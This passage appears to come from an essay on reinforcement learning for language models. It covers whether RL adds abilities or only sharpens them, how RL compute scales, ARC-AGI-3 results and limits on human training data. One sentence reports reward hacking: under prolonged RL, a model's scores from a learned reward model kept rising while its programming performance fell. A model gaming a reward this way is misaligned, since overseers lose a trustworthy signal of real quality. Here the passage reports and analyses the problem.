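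An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL raises the pass rate on A to 90% but reduces it to zero on B, because the model stops trying the unusual approach that B needs. The average pass rate with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the RL-trained model solves only A.

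A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess some of the answers, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in one set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL version for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely in coding, where a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models more reliable without giving them new ways to reason, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend what the models could solve. They limit this conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training or many rounds of interaction with an environment might do more.

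Some evidence already suggested that RL can extend what a model can solve. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that an RL-trained 24-billion-parameter Mistral model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model for up to 128 attempts. The choice of base model may explain part of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models in mathematics. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL extended the range of problems a model could solve.

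Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Ring-Zero* that both sides are right about different stages. They applied zero RL to a model with a trillion parameters. In the first phase, which they call discovery, the range of problems it could solve grew. In a longer second phase, sharpening, it became more reliable within that range. It also learned from fewer samples and reached a higher level of performance than a model with 104 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues describe discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", which implies that pretraining had already formed these pathways.

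The case that RL teaches new abilities is stronger when agents use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They trained one by RL and the other to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 problems. Some questions need two searches in order, such as looking up a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table shows how many of 100 new problems each copy solved at least once in 64 attempts.

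| Type of problem | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, RL gained five problems and lost one. This is weak evidence, because six coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a problem is beyond a model, since a model with a 1% pass rate fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. The evidence from the comparison with imitation is stronger. The RL copy solved nine problems that the imitating copy didn't, and the reverse happened only once. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. The mathematics row is little evidence about RL in mathematics, because the training included no mathematics.

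*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for multi-turn agents, where the RL version keeps its advantage as the number of attempts grows.

Demonstrations can still do far more than RL when the base model rarely succeeds. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) introduces a test in which models diagnose faults in AI training runs. On its harder problems, training on 1,200 demonstrations raised a model's score from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of RL from the same base model raised it only to 0.314. Adding 60 steps of RL after the demonstrations brought no detectable gain on familiar kinds of problem and only 0.33 points out of 100 on unfamiliar ones. These results show that demonstrations work faster, but the RL runs were very short compared with R1-Zero's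 10,400 steps, and RL might have caught up with more training.

Cai and colleagues combined the two methods. They found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied ordinary RL. They repeated this cycle three times. The share of test problems that the models solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary RL alone reduced it by 0.5 points. A few examples can therefore give RL something to reinforce, although the researchers also selected the practice problems more carefully, which may account for some of the gain.

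Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about once in five billion attempts. If RL raises this to 98%, the model completes it about once in eight attempts. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but the agent can now do a job it would almost never have finished before. This may be why RL seems to add more in long tasks with tools than in short mathematics problems. The example doesn't show that RL can supply a fact or technique the model has no way to stumble on.

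### What more RL compute buys

Even if RL can add abilities, the computation it needs could limit how far developers take it. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated this from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The charts show the score on AIME rising roughly in a straight line when the compute C is on a logarithmic scale:

score = a + b × log₁₀ C

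Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much for inference, which means letting the finished model write more before it answers, raised it from about 20% to 80%. The slope b is therefore about half as large for RL, so going from 20% to 80% takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute, or a 10,000-fold increase for RL compared with 100-fold for inference. A later OpenAI chart shows a similar rise, from about 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute from the start of o1's curve to the end of o3's.

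Ord compares this with pretraining by using earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. He estimates that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match that 100-fold increase. This figure is much less certain than the comparison between RL and inference, because it combines results from different kinds of model, including programs that play board games.

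Developers at first used so little compute for RL that they could scale it up without adding much to the total. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total, with pretraining counted as 1 unit.

| RL compute at the start | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 450% |

Companies rarely disclose where they are in this table. The estimate for R1-Zero puts it just above the top row, at 0.005. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which would put it in the bottom row. Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Outsiders have little firm evidence about the split in 2026.

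As critics of Ord pointed out, a constant shortage of information in the rewards can't explain the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as another method, its score would be

a + b × log₁₀ (C / 10,000) = a − 4b + b × log₁₀ C

The line moves down by a fixed amount, but its slope stays b. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Ord accepted this, and suggested that longer attempts might be part of the reason. R1-Zero wrote longer solutions as it trained. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of attempts. A hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many attempts, which halves the slope. If this is right, developers could improve the slope by keeping attempts short, at least on tasks that allow it.

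Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) doubts that the 10,000-fold figure describes RL in general. The figure is based on a few points from one company's charts, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. Epoch AI also cites a study of RL scaling in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests. This shows that the slope depends on the method, but the study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't establish the slope for the largest models.

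Epoch AI also argues that the cost of inference falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of skill falls five- to tenfold each year, though it warns that small models trained to copy large ones may do better on tests than in real work. This answers Ord's concern about what users pay, but it doesn't make further RL training cheaper.

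### Games without instructions

Human text covers mathematics and coding well, but it should help agents less with ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score was on the Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way.

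This rise is strong evidence against the idea that agents built on human data can't cope with unfamiliar worlds. The models learn each game while they play it, without changing their parameters. But several things could explain the improvement, and the scores can't separate them:

- **Practice on similar games.** Once developers know what a test looks like, they can train on thousands of imitations, which models can now write very cheaply. Companies don't publish lists of their training environments, so outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar the games really were.
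- **The software around the model.** On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps from earlier in the game. Good note-taking may therefore matter as much as good reasoning.
- **Human concepts.** People designed the games for people to solve. A model that has read about objects, obstacles and goals may recognise them here, as the players in Dubey's experiments recognised a key and a door.

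To find out how much the human data helps, researchers would need the score of an agent trained in many games but never on human data. It might do worse because it lacks human concepts, or better because it had to learn everything by exploring. XLand's agents come closest, but they were tested on different games.

### Why environments may become more important

One practical reason for developers to rely more on environments is that human text is finite. Tong and colleagues estimate that the optimal amount of training text grows about 3.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a model trained with 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3-Base would need about 170 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were around 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if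 trends continued. Their estimate is rough, and developers can also add video or reuse text, though each repetition teaches a model less. In a sandbox, a model can keep making new attempts indefinitely, although developers can run out of useful tasks to give it.

The quality of human data may become a tighter limit than its quantity. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out an argument about what happens as models approach the level of the best human experts:

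1. Developers now improve their data mostly by extracting what people already know. They filter web pages, pay experts for demonstrations, and build environments in which a model has to reproduce software that people wrote.
2. No person can demonstrate work that is better than the best human work.
3. Above that level, developers or their models have to construct better data instead of extracting it. A model might think for a long time to produce a better solution than it could write quickly, and then train on that solution. Or it might practise in an environment that demands better work than any that exists.
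4. Constructing data is harder than extracting it, so progress will slow.
5. It won't stop, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

Forethought doesn't expect the slowdown to be severe. It would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a period in which AI systems improve AI software very rapidly. It also argues that the slowdown would be about the same at each later stage, so each step could still be faster than the last. It notes that developers have already come close to the human limit in many areas, and that the effect may be small if progress there hasn't slowed.

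The fifth step is the most doubtful. It holds for a proof or a program with good tests, but is much less clear for a business plan or a choice of research topic, whose results may take years and still be hard to judge. DeepSeek had a mild version of this problem. It had no reliable rule for scoring writing, so it trained a second model on comparisons of answers and used that model's scores as the reward. When RL continued for too long, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. If checking becomes harder as the work gets better, the handicap would grow from one stage to the next instead of staying the same.

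Forethought describes a second difficulty caused by starting with human data. Models learn current AI methods from millions of explanations, examples and pieces of code that people have written. If an AI system invents a new method, nobody will have written about it, so the next model may be worse at using that method than existing ones. The system could write its own explanations and exercises, but it would have to produce a great many, because current models need far more examples than people do.

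How much training can move to environments also depends on how well the skills agents practice there transfer to new tasks. Forethought thinks this transfer is still fairly limited. If so, developers would need environments for most parts of every job they want to automate. Some people see this as a sign that models lack people's general ability to learn. Others reply that a company could keep finding missing skills, building environments for them and training agents in those environments until the agents could do most jobs, especially if the agents built the environments themselves. This is plausible for work that a program can check, but someone would still have to decide what good work looks like.
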